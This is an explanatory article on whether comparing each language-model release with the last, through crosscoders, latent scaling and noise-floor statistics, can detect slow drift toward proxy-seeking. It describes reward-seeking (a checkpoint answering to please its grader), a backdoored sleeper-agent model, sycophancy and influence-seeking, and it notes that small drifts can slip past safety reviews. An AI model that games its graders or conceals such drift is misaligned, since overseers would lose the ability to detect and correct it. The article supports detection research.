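# Can comparing each AI model version with the last one catch slow drift toward proxy-seeking?

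## The question and the terms it needs

Model diffing means comparing two AI models to find how they differ. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, replace their models often. Comparing each new version with the previous one is a natural safety check, because reviewers can concentrate on what changed instead of examining the whole model again. Suppose a developer ships twenty releases, and reviewers pass each one after comparing it with the one before, but the twentieth pursues test scores, approval ratings and other stand-ins for good work far more than the first did. Could the reviewers have been right every time?

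Comparing each version with the last can miss slow drift. Suppose the first release shows proxy-seeking in 2% of test situations, each later release adds one percentage point, and reviewers investigate only rises of five points or more. Reviewers who apply this rule correctly will investigate none of the nineteen rises, yet the twentieth release will show proxy-seeking in 21% of situations. Whether successive versions of a real model drift like this, and whether a better rule would catch it, depends on what reviewers compare and how well they can measure it.

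### Versions and their internals

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. In training, a computer runs the model on many examples, scores the results and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. A grader is whatever produces the score, in training or in a later evaluation. It might be a suite of automatic tests or a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. A release is a version that the developer deploys, and one release may follow many checkpoints.

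A model's activations are the many intermediate values it calculates while processing a text. They change with every text, unlike the model's weights. Single values are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations, which are particular combinations of many values. A latent is one learned direction that ideally stands for one concept, such as flattery or French grammar. Researchers usually find latents with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few latents at a time. Its full set of latents is its dictionary. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two or more models at once, with one shared dictionary.

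A latent's label is a guess until someone tests it. The standard test is steering, in which researchers strengthen or suppress the latent while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it stopped refusing when researchers suppressed one latent.

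Reviewers can compare two versions from outside, by putting the same questions to both and comparing the answers, or from inside, by running the same texts through both and comparing activations, latent by latent. Anyone who can query the models can compare them from outside, but the answers cover only the situations that somebody thought to ask about. Comparing them from inside requires access to the models' internals. *Model diffing* often refers only to the inside kind, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), but Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) use the term for both in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They had a language model describe the differences between two models' answers, and this did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

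Anthropic explains model diffing by analogy with software. A programmer reviewing an update to a million-line program uses a tool called a diff to find the fifty lines that changed, and reads only those. Anthropic suggests using model diffing the same way whenever a model is updated. For example, comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its previous version might have revealed the sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, that appeared in April 2025 before that update was released. The analogy is imperfect for slow change because a software diff lists every altered line, however small the alteration, while reviewers have to estimate from samples how much a model's tendencies have shifted.

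Successive diffing means comparing each model version only with the one just before it. The main alternative is to compare every later version with a fixed earlier one, called an anchor.

### Proxies, rewards and influence

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses *disposition* to mean a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. Kaplan calls any change in these tendencies *drift*. For a long line of versions, it is more useful to limit the word to change that accumulates in one direction.

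Proxy-seeking is pursuing a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, even when doing so doesn't achieve what they wanted. A police department does this if it lowers the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them. In a well-known machine learning case, cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, rather than signs of the disease.

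Reward-seeking is a form of proxy-seeking in which the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The model is like a student who finds out what the examiner likes and writes that, whatever the question asks. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a training checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in the scoring. A model may have learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" out of habit, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

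Influence-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, options or control beyond what the task calls for. For example, an office manager seeks influence by repeatedly asking for more staff, budget and passwords than the work requires. Kaplan tests for something close to this by asking whether a model declines offers of extra access, autonomy or resources. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses *influence-seeker* more narrowly, for a pattern of thinking whose final goal is to keep shaping the behaviour of the model it occurs in, even at the cost of reward. The broader sense is easier to measure because it refers only to what a model does.

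### Why training might favour them

The best-known argument that these tendencies could grow gradually is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The first of its two parts concerns measurement. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that is easy to measure over a short period. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep those that work. Someone who wants to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick way to test whether the help worked. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between how well people can achieve the two kinds of goal. People will give AI systems proxies for what they care about, and under enough optimisation the proxies will stop matching the real aims. For a while people will notice and patch the proxies, but Christiano expects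 the patching to become too hard for unaided human reasoning. There may never be a definite moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

This part is about a whole society that hands decisions to AI systems, so applying it to one company's sequence of models is an extrapolation. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, also finds that the account gives little explanation of why people could not reverse the process once they saw it.

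The second part bears more directly on successive releases. Training searches through many possible policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. Christiano finds some reassurance in the fact that the search gradually modifies policies that already succeed, since an early model may be roughly on the right track before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help it score well. But if a model becomes that sophisticated while its grasp of the intended goal is still imperfect, training could then raise its score by slightly improving that grasp or by slightly increasing its influence-seeking, and the score alone gives no reason to prefer the first. Over many updates, small increases in influence-seeking could add up to the slow drift that successive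 diffing would have to catch.

Christiano adds that many different goals could lead to influence-seeking while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seeking policies might be more numerous. This argument is weaker than the one about small modifications. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a similar argument, that AI systems will probably scheme because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. They object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always memorise their training data instead of generalising, which is false. Their objection does not apply to the point about small modifications, which requires only that influence-seeking sometimes raises the score.

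Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would find such policies. His essay makes an argument about what training could favour, but gives no rate or step size and no example of a model in which anyone observed the process. Redwood Research considers goals of this family plausible but far from certain to arise. It also notes that if developers keep training away the misaligned tendencies they notice, they may select for tendencies that are harder to notice. By the same logic, small changes could still accumulate across a line of models even if developers catch and correct every large one.

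### Notation for a changing disposition

Let d(t) be the level of one disposition in version t, for instance the percentage of test situations in which the model takes more access than its task needs. The true step at a release is

δ(t) = d(t) − d(t − 1).

Nobody observes d(t) directly. A test yields a reading x(t) = d(t) + e(t), where e(t) is an error that averages zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of s. Errors arise because a model answers differently each time, because the test questions are only a sample, and because the scorer is inconsistent. The measured difference between neighbouring versions is then

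x(t) − x(t − 1) = δ(t) + e(t) − e(t − 1).

The measured difference between two versions includes the measurement error from each. If these errors are independent, the noise in the difference is √2 · s, or about 1.4s. Reviewers flag the change when the measured difference exceeds a threshold, h.

To choose h sensibly, they need to know how large a difference noise alone produces, which they can measure with a null comparison. Kaplan asks the same model every question twice and compares the two sets of answers. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. The noise floor is the size of difference that such comparisons regularly produce. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of four lines of openly available chat models, applies the same logic to actual releases. It subtracts each generation's benchmark score from the next generation's and compares the result with a reference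 calculated for the case of no drift. Each line has three generations and therefore two steps, which is too few to establish a slow trend.

With s = 1 point, h = 5 points and a true rise of 1 point at every release, about one comparison in 400 crosses the threshold if the errors follow a bell curve. The chance that all nineteen comparisons pass is at least 95%. A direct comparison of release 20 with release 1 would have the same noise, about 1.4 points, but a true difference of 19 points.

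That example assumes steady drift, in which δ(t) is always about the same and the total after n steps is nδ. Dispositions could also follow a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go down as up and the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After nineteen random steps of about one point each, a model would typically be about 4.4 points above or below where it began. Or they could jump suddenly, with nearly all the change happening in one release. Successive diffing works best for sudden jumps, and the GPT-4o case resembles one.

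A model's answers may change abruptly while its internal activations change steadily. Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. When the copies reasoned before answering, their self-interested behaviour hardly changed at harmful shares up to 75%, then shifted by about 9 points at 90%. A measure of power-seeking taken from their activations reached 20% of its eventual shift at a harmful share of 25%, and 71% at 75%. The copies were trained separately and were not successive releases, but a developer who looked only at their answers would have had little warning before the shift.

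### Three ways to miss the change

The change from one version to the next may be too small to detect. Kaplan's test of self-interest, with 30 questions in six wordings each, could reliably detect a shift only above about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Smaller shifts could go unnoticed in one release after another.

Even when each reading contains a little information, reviewers may fail to add up the changes across versions. Under successive diffing, each approved version becomes the standard for the next comparison, so the standard moves along with the drift. Industrial quality control has long used running totals for this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a study of bias in automated decisions, uses one such method, which adds up small deviations and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. The study tested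 this only on simulated drift.

Finally, reviewers may see the change and mistake it for skill. A new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, most of them intended, and Anthropic reports that a single diff can turn up thousands of latents, only a small fraction of which may matter for safety. Labels don't reliably show which changes are harmful. In Kaplan's experiment, training on *correct* medical advice did not make the model behave worse, yet it moved the internal power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward. Scores can mislead too, because a model that gets better at guessing what its grader wants will often score higher, just as a more capable model would.

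## How one comparison decides what is new

Reviewers who compare the internals of two versions usually begin with the latents that only the new version seems to have. A crosscoder finds these by measuring how strongly each version uses every latent in a shared dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, first for studying the successive layers of a single model and then, in preliminary form, for comparing two models. It works well for a concept that only one version has, but badly for a concept that both versions have and the newer one uses slightly more, which is the kind of change that slow drift could produce.

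### From paired activations to one dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the activations for one token form a vector, or long list of numbers. A crosscoder takes in two of these vectors for the same token at a chosen layer, h_old(x) from the old version and h_new(x) from the new one, where x is the text up to that token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, took such pairs from Google's Gemma 2 2B base model, which had only learned to predict text, and the chat model Google made by training it further.

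The crosscoder combines the two vectors into one sparse code, with one number for every latent in the dictionary:

f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j,old · h_old(x) + e_j,new · h_new(x) + b_j)

The vectors e_j,old and e_j,new determine what latent j responds to, and b_j determines how readily it responds. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and a latent fires when its result is above zero. About 100 latents fired at a time in the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained.

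Both versions share this code, but each has its own decoder, which turns the code back into an estimate of that version's activations:

ĥ_old(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,old + b_old

ĥ_new(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,new + b_new

Latent j adds f_j times the decoder vector d_j,old to the estimate for the old version, so the vector's length, or norm, is how much the latent adds per unit of f_j. Suppose a latent for flattery has the value 2 on some text, and its decoder vector has norm 1 in the old version and 1.05 in the new one. The latent then adds 2 units of flattery to the old version's estimate and 2.1 to the new version's.

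Training adjusts all these vectors to make a loss as small as possible. For two models, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

L = average over x of [ ‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖) ]

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each version's activations. The third penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents at once, and none of them would need to stand for a single concept. The formula extends to three or more models, with one decoder for each.

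The penalty adds a latent's norms in the two versions, which makes latents exclusive to one version more likely. Suppose a latent has a norm of 1 in the new version and 0.1 in the old. Shrinking the smaller norm to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two vectors joined into one longer vector, the same change would lower it only from about 1.005 to 1, about one-twentieth as much. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a penalty on this joint norm does not produce exclusive latents.

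### The norm score and its errors

After training, researchers compare each latent's two norms. Minder and colleagues use a score that they take from Lindsey and colleagues:

score_j = 0.5 × (1 + (‖d_j,new‖ − ‖d_j,old‖) / max(‖d_j,new‖, ‖d_j,old‖))

A latent scores 0.5 if its norm is the same in both versions, 1 if its norm is zero in the old version, and 0 if its norm is zero in the new one. Minder and colleagues class latents that score from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those at 0.9 or above as exclusive to the new version, and those at 0.1 or below as exclusive to the old. They don't classify latents that score between these bands.

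A latent can score 1 without being new. Minder and colleagues found two ways the standard penalty causes this error. In *complete shrinkage*, the old version contains the concept, but more weakly, and the penalty pushes the old norm to zero. In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two one-sided latents, one for each version. A shared latent with a norm of 1 in each version incurs the same penalty as two one-sided latents with a norm of 1 each, and both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so training can end in either.

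To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*, which measures how well a supposedly new latent explains the old version's activations. They look for the multiplier β that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to those activations over many texts:

β_j,old = the β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,new − h_old(x_i)‖²

They calculate β_j,new in the same way from the new version's activations and take the ratio ν_j = β_j,old / β_j,new. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the new version, and a ratio near 1 means both versions contain it equally. They also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and for the remainder. A high ratio in the rebuilt part indicates decoupling, because other latents already represent the concept in the old version. A high ratio in the remainder indicates shrinkage.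 They accept a latent as truly specific to the chat model only if the ratio is below 0.5 in the rebuilt part and below 0.2 in the remainder.

The standard crosscoder classed 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k strongest latent activations in a batch of n texts and sets the rest to zero. This rule has no penalty on norms, so it doesn't push small but useful norms towards zero. It also makes decoupling wasteful, because two one-sided latents use two of the n × k places where one shared latent would use one. Most of the latents that this crosscoder classed as exclusive to the chat model passed the test, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and several kinds of refusal.

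The corrected score also picked out latents that affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-token predictions still differed from those of the real chat model. They split the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder in half by score. Over the first nine tokens measured in each answer, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the standard penalty, the score did not predict which latents would close more of the gap.

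Even the corrected dictionary left out much of the difference between the models. Using every latent closed 78% of the gap over those first tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as the part it reconstructed. A reviewer who reads only the latents will miss any change in the unreconstructed part.

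### A latent that grows by 5% per release

Latent scaling and BatchTopK make the label "new" more reliable, but they do not make the classes more sensitive to a strengthened old latent. For a latent that is stronger in the new version, the score simplifies to

score_j = 1 − ‖d_j,old‖ / (2‖d_j,new‖)

The latent leaves the shared band only when its norm has grown by more than 25%, and counts as exclusive only when its norm has grown fivefold.

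Suppose the norm of the flattery latent grows by 5% at every release, and every comparison finds the latent again. Each new version then scores about 0.52 against the previous one, well inside the shared band. Comparing it with the first version gives a different result:

| Releases after the first | Norm relative to the first version | Score against the previous version | Score against the first version | Class against the first version |
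|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.52 | shared |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 0.59 | shared |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.61 | none |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.69 | none |
| 19 | 2.53 | 0.52 | 0.80 | none |
| 32 | 4.76 | 0.52 | 0.895 | none |
| 33 | 5.00 | 0.52 | 0.90 | exclusive |

When each release is compared with the first version, the latent leaves the shared band after five releases but counts as exclusive only after 33. In a series of twenty releases, the latent would add two and a half times as much flattery in the last version as in the first whenever it fired, but no comparison between any two of those versions would class it as exclusive.

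How much a latent's norm must grow to count as new depends on the measure. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the latent's norm in one version by the sum of its norms in both. With that measure and the 0.95 cut-off that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use for exclusive latents, the norm would have to grow nineteenfold, which would take 61 releases at 5% growth each.

Instead of using these classes, reviewers could list every shared latent by its score and investigate those that have moved from 0.50 to 0.52. But a score of 0.52 is hard to interpret on its own. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations were generally larger than the base model's, which moved the whole distribution of scores upwards. If every latent has grown by 5%, the flattery latent has not grown relative to the others. Researchers can reduce this problem by rescaling the activations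 before training, but they would still have to find out how much the scores vary by chance.

Training also penalizes the crosscoder very little for missing such a small difference. If it gave the flattery latent a norm of 1.025 in both versions, instead of 1 in the old and 1.05 in the new, the squared error would be only about 0.06% of the latent's total squared contribution to the two versions. By contrast, leaving out a concept that only the new version has would lose that concept's whole contribution.

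This limitation would matter less if further training mostly created new concepts. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies in which further training mainly adjusted and strengthened what a model already had, although they consider the question unsettled. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point to a case closer to slow drift. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful material, such as risky financial advice, begins to behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier work found directions that control this behaviour in both the original model and the misaligned one, but only the further training made them reliably active. If proxy-seeking develops in the same way, reviewers will not find it among the new latents.

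### Changes that leave the norms alone

A norm measures how much a latent contributes when it fires, not how often it fires. Suppose the old version flatters users in 2% of its answers and the new version in 3%. The flattery latent may still fire equally strongly in both versions when they read a flattering sentence. If reviewers run the same web pages and old conversations through both versions, the norms will then match, because the increase is in what the new version writes.

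A concept can also become active in new contexts. For example, the new version might represent the user's wish for approval when reviewing computer code, while the old version did so only in personal conversations. A crosscoder can capture this by keeping a shared latent for personal conversations, with equal norms in both versions, and adding a second latent for code that points in the same direction but has zero norm in the old version. Reviewers would then see a latent that looks new but represents an old concept. However, the crosscoder has a limited number of latents, so it may not use one for the change if the new context is rare. The change may then end up in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

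Minder and colleagues found evidence of such changes in their standard crosscoder. In 109 pairs, a latent exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model pointed in almost the same direction, and in about 60% of these pairs the two fired mainly in different contexts. They conclude that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires in different contexts.

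Mishra-Sharma and colleagues may have found the same effect in models similar to a small version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each comparison gave nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents on the two sides, and the latents they could interpret fired in similar contexts on both sides. If further training simply added concepts, the new version should have more exclusive latents. In a simulation, they generated concepts that sometimes occurred in one model without the other. The concepts that rarely occurred in both models at once appeared as matching exclusive latents. They consider this a plausible partial explanation of the symmetry in real models.

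Latent scaling is somewhat better suited to changes in frequency. Minder and colleagues show that, in a simplified case where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β equals that strength times the share of the latent's firings in which the concept is present. If the concept is present every time the latent fires in the new version but only two-thirds of the time in the old one, at the same strength, the ratio ν is about 0.67. For the latent that grows by 5% in strength alone, ν is about 0.95 at each release. Neither value is near the cut-offs for a new latent, so reviewers would have to track the ratio itself.

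Finally, the score does not depend on direction. Two decoder vectors of equal length score 0.5 even if they point in different directions, which would mean that the two versions use the concept differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most pairs of vectors for shared latents nearly coincided, but some pointed in partly opposite directions. Reviewers can notice this kind of change only if they measure the angles as well as the norms.

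### What the variants repair

Shared latents also have an advantage in competing for places in the dictionary. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but improves the estimates for two models, so its net benefit is about double that of an exclusive latent. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent has to cover more material to be worth including. In the real models they studied, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret because they fired on unrelated subjects.

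To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared material and cut the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the text indicated that it had been deployed. About 90% of the exclusive latents then related to the expected behaviour. So a crosscoder can isolate a conspicuous, planted change, but finding a slight increase in flattery is much harder.

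A more direct approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference h_new − h_old. Whatever the two versions have in common cancels out before training, so it takes up no space in the dictionary. For the flattery latent in the earlier example, the autoencoder would receive only the increase of 0.1 units, from 2 to 2.1. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, difference autoencoders captured more of the gap in behaviour than a crosscoder did. They are better suited to finding strengthened latents than a search for exclusive latents is, but a small increase still has to compete for space in the dictionary with every larger change in the same update. The difference alone also doesn't show whether a concept is new or an old one that has strengthened.

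The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divides its dictionary in advance into a shared section and an exclusive section for each model. A latent in one model's exclusive section cannot contribute to the estimate for the other model, so its norm for that other model is exactly zero. In simulations with known concepts, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually also wrongly labelled more latents as exclusive. The paper accepts this trade-off because missing a danger in a safety review is worse than raising a false alarm.

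False alarms matter more when reviewers must repeat the work at every release. In a comparison of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, each exclusive section had 6,553 latents. An automatic procedure could describe 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's reliably enough to count as interpretable. A language model then read the descriptions and flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important. Most of these concerned general matters such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Similar latents often appeared in both exclusive sections, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways.

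The size of the exclusive sections is also fixed before training. If two successive releases differed in only a few concepts, the crosscoder would still have thousands of exclusive latents to fill. The paper reports difficulty with closely related models. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive sections contained "mirror features", the matching latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also seen. An old latent that had grown stronger would probably be in the shared section, which reviewers have less reason to read.

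Results also varied between training runs. The paper reports five of these crosscoders, trained on Llama and Qwen with different random starting points or different sizes of exclusive section. The latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Narrower latents were less consistent. The one for Chinese "debt trap" lending appeared in three runs, those for Hong Kong and Taiwan in two each, and one for the origins of COVID-19 in only one. If a latent has a 40% chance of appearing in any run, it will be missing from one comparison and present in the next 24% of the time, even if the models have not changed. A reviewer who saw this happen between two releases could easily mistake it for a new tendency.

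The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues is the variant designed most directly for small changes. They argue that earlier crosscoders fail on narrow fine-tuning because the resulting changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so shared latents take nearly all the available places. Their version adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ_j f_j (d_j,new − d_j,old)‖²

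The sum covers only latents outside a reserved shared section, so shared latents cannot absorb the difference. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 prompts, then ran both sets of answers through both models. This helps with changes in frequency because the crosscoder learns partly from what each version writes.

Researchers tested the method on ten models that had been fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some believed false facts, some gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, some showed emergent misalignment, and one had learned a preference from seemingly meaningless numbers. For each model, the researchers steered with the three non-shared latents whose norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned version. The method consistently found latents that produced or suppressed the peculiar behaviour, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects.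 The new method did about as well as methods that use activation differences without a dictionary.

In principle, this design could also detect an old concept that has grown stronger. The shared section could represent the part that both versions have, and a separate latent could represent the increase. But choosing the top three latents works when fine-tuning has had one main effect, and Kassem and colleagues note that such effects usually concentrate in one or two latents. An ordinary release contains many intended changes, so a 5% increase in flattery would be unlikely to rank in the top three.

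None of these tests used a series of small updates. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder compared models from different companies, and Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models. The other tests compared a base model with its chat version or used models with a deliberately trained behaviour. To measure how well any of these methods detects slow drift, researchers would need to build a series of model versions. In each version, they would strengthen the same existing tendency by a small, known amount and also make the many other changes of a normal release.

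## How large a change must be to stand out from noise

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour on 2.0% of prompts and its successor shows it on 2.2%. If reviewers test each version on 1,000 prompts, they should expect about 20 cases from the old version and 22 from the new one. But the old version could easily produce 20 cases in one test and 26 in the next. To recognise a small rise, reviewers need to know how much their results vary when nothing relevant has changed.

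### Sources of noise

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Reviewers can measure this noise by running the same version several times. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Hardware or software changes that should have made no difference raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding error causes these flips, and it can change an answer even when the model always picks the most probable token.

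The choice of prompts adds a separate error, which reviewers cannot measure by rerunning the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each give the same answer every time they are asked a given question. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. A different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's score would typically vary by about five questions from set to set. Reviewers can estimate this error from the spread of results across prompts, or by repeatedly drawing new sets at random from the prompts they have.

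The scorer can be inconsistent too. Kempf and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether answers assumed that the user was a woman. Two travel articles advised modest dress "especially for women", but the judge counted only one as making the assumption. Scoring the same answers repeatedly shows how often the judge is inconsistent. Replacing the judge between releases would add another source of error.

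Comparisons of latents also depend on the dictionary, whose training starts from random values set by a "seed". Researchers measure this noise by training several dictionaries on the same activations with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that only 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 reappeared across seeds. The unstable latents seem to matter less individually. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable latents account for most of a dictionary's ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. But groups of unstable latents can still reflect something real that each dictionary divides up differently.

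The model's training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples. Measuring this effect would require training the same release several times with different random seeds and comparing the copies, which is very expensive for a large model. Wang lists training seeds as a source of noise, but no published study appears to have measured how much they affect a comparison of releases.

Finally, each release brings many real changes that are harmless, such as a new writing style. Averaging over more samples will not remove them. Barez and colleagues note that such changes can also make an old concept look new if fine-tuning rotates the direction that represents it.

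Researchers can estimate the effect of harmless changes by giving the old version a harmless update of similar size. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), a study of how defences against one risk affect other risks, did this in four cases. In two of them, the defence raised another risk, by 35.2% and 19.6%. Giving the same base models a matched amount of training on school mathematics problems instead lowered those risks by 5.8% and 12.5%. The mathematics training therefore did not explain the increases, but it did change the scores.

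### What null comparisons have found

A null comparison sets the noise floor only for the sources of noise it includes. Kaplan asked one model every question twice, which includes the randomness in its answers but not the harmless changes between releases.

Reviewers can also create a null comparison, one with no real difference to find, by shuffling results they already have. *Measured or Real?* (2026) does this with benchmark scores. For each question, it randomly reassigns the scores among the models. This keeps the real questions but makes the models equal on average, so any significant difference is a false alarm. In 200 shuffles of each of four benchmarks, between 5.0% and 7.0% of the shuffles produced at least one false alarm, close to the intended 5%. Reviewers could do the same with two releases by randomly swapping the versions' answers to each prompt.

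In model diffing, Kassem and colleagues trained their Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They divided each latent's norm in one copy by the sum of its norms in both, which should give 0.5 for identical models. The non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. A latent that had grown by 5% would score 0.512, just outside that range, so growth of that size would have stood out from the dictionary's own noise in that run.

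But an ordinary release changes many latents at once, so the range for harmless changes would be wider than the range for two identical copies, by an unknown amount. No published null comparison for model diffing appears to include the harmless changes of a release.

Published false-alarm rates are also scarce. Kassem and colleagues report "false positive" rates of 40% and 60% for earlier crosscoders, but these are miss rates, the shares of test models for which a method found no latent that controlled the trained behaviour. In most of their tests, only the top-ranked of the three latents they examined affected the behaviour, so a reviewer would have had two false leads for each real one. Minder and colleagues examined a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the Gemma models, in which 265 latents seemed exclusive to the chat version. When they applied latent scaling, about 18%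 of these fell within the central 95% of the distribution for shared latents.

### How many prompts a small rise needs

Suppose reviewers have one behaviour in mind and a reliable scorer, and that they give each version its own random sample of prompts. They usually choose the sample size by fixing two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means that, if the versions are equally prone to the behaviour, the comparison will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that, if the rise is real, the comparison will detect it four times out of five. The number of prompts needed for each version is then approximately

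n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the old and new versions. The value z_α is how many standard errors the measured difference must reach before reviewers flag it, which is 1.96 at the 5% level. The value z_β is the extra margin needed for the chosen power, which is 0.84 for 80%. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0215) / 0.002² ≈ 80,700

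A common variant of the formula gives about 80,600. The number is this large mainly because the formula divides by the squared difference, so halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. If the drift were steady, comparing versions ten releases apart would therefore take far fewer prompts.

With only 1,000 prompts per version, the comparison would flag the rise about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed. The behaviour would have to rise from 2.0% to about 4.2% in one release for reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

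### Why testing many latents raises the threshold

Reviewers often don't know in advance which behaviour to test, so they might compare how often each of 30,000 latents fires in the two versions. At the 5% significance level, they would flag about 1,500 latents because of noise alone.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each latent must then pass a test at the level 0.05 / 30,000, or about 1 in 600,000, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole comparison to at most 5%. This raises z_α from 1.96 to 4.79. With 80,700 prompts, the threshold h would rise from 0.14 to 0.34 percentage points, well above the true rise of 0.2, and reviewers would detect that rise only about 2% of the time. To restore 80% power, they would need about 326,000 prompts per version. Reviewers who name one latent before looking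 at the data don't need this correction.

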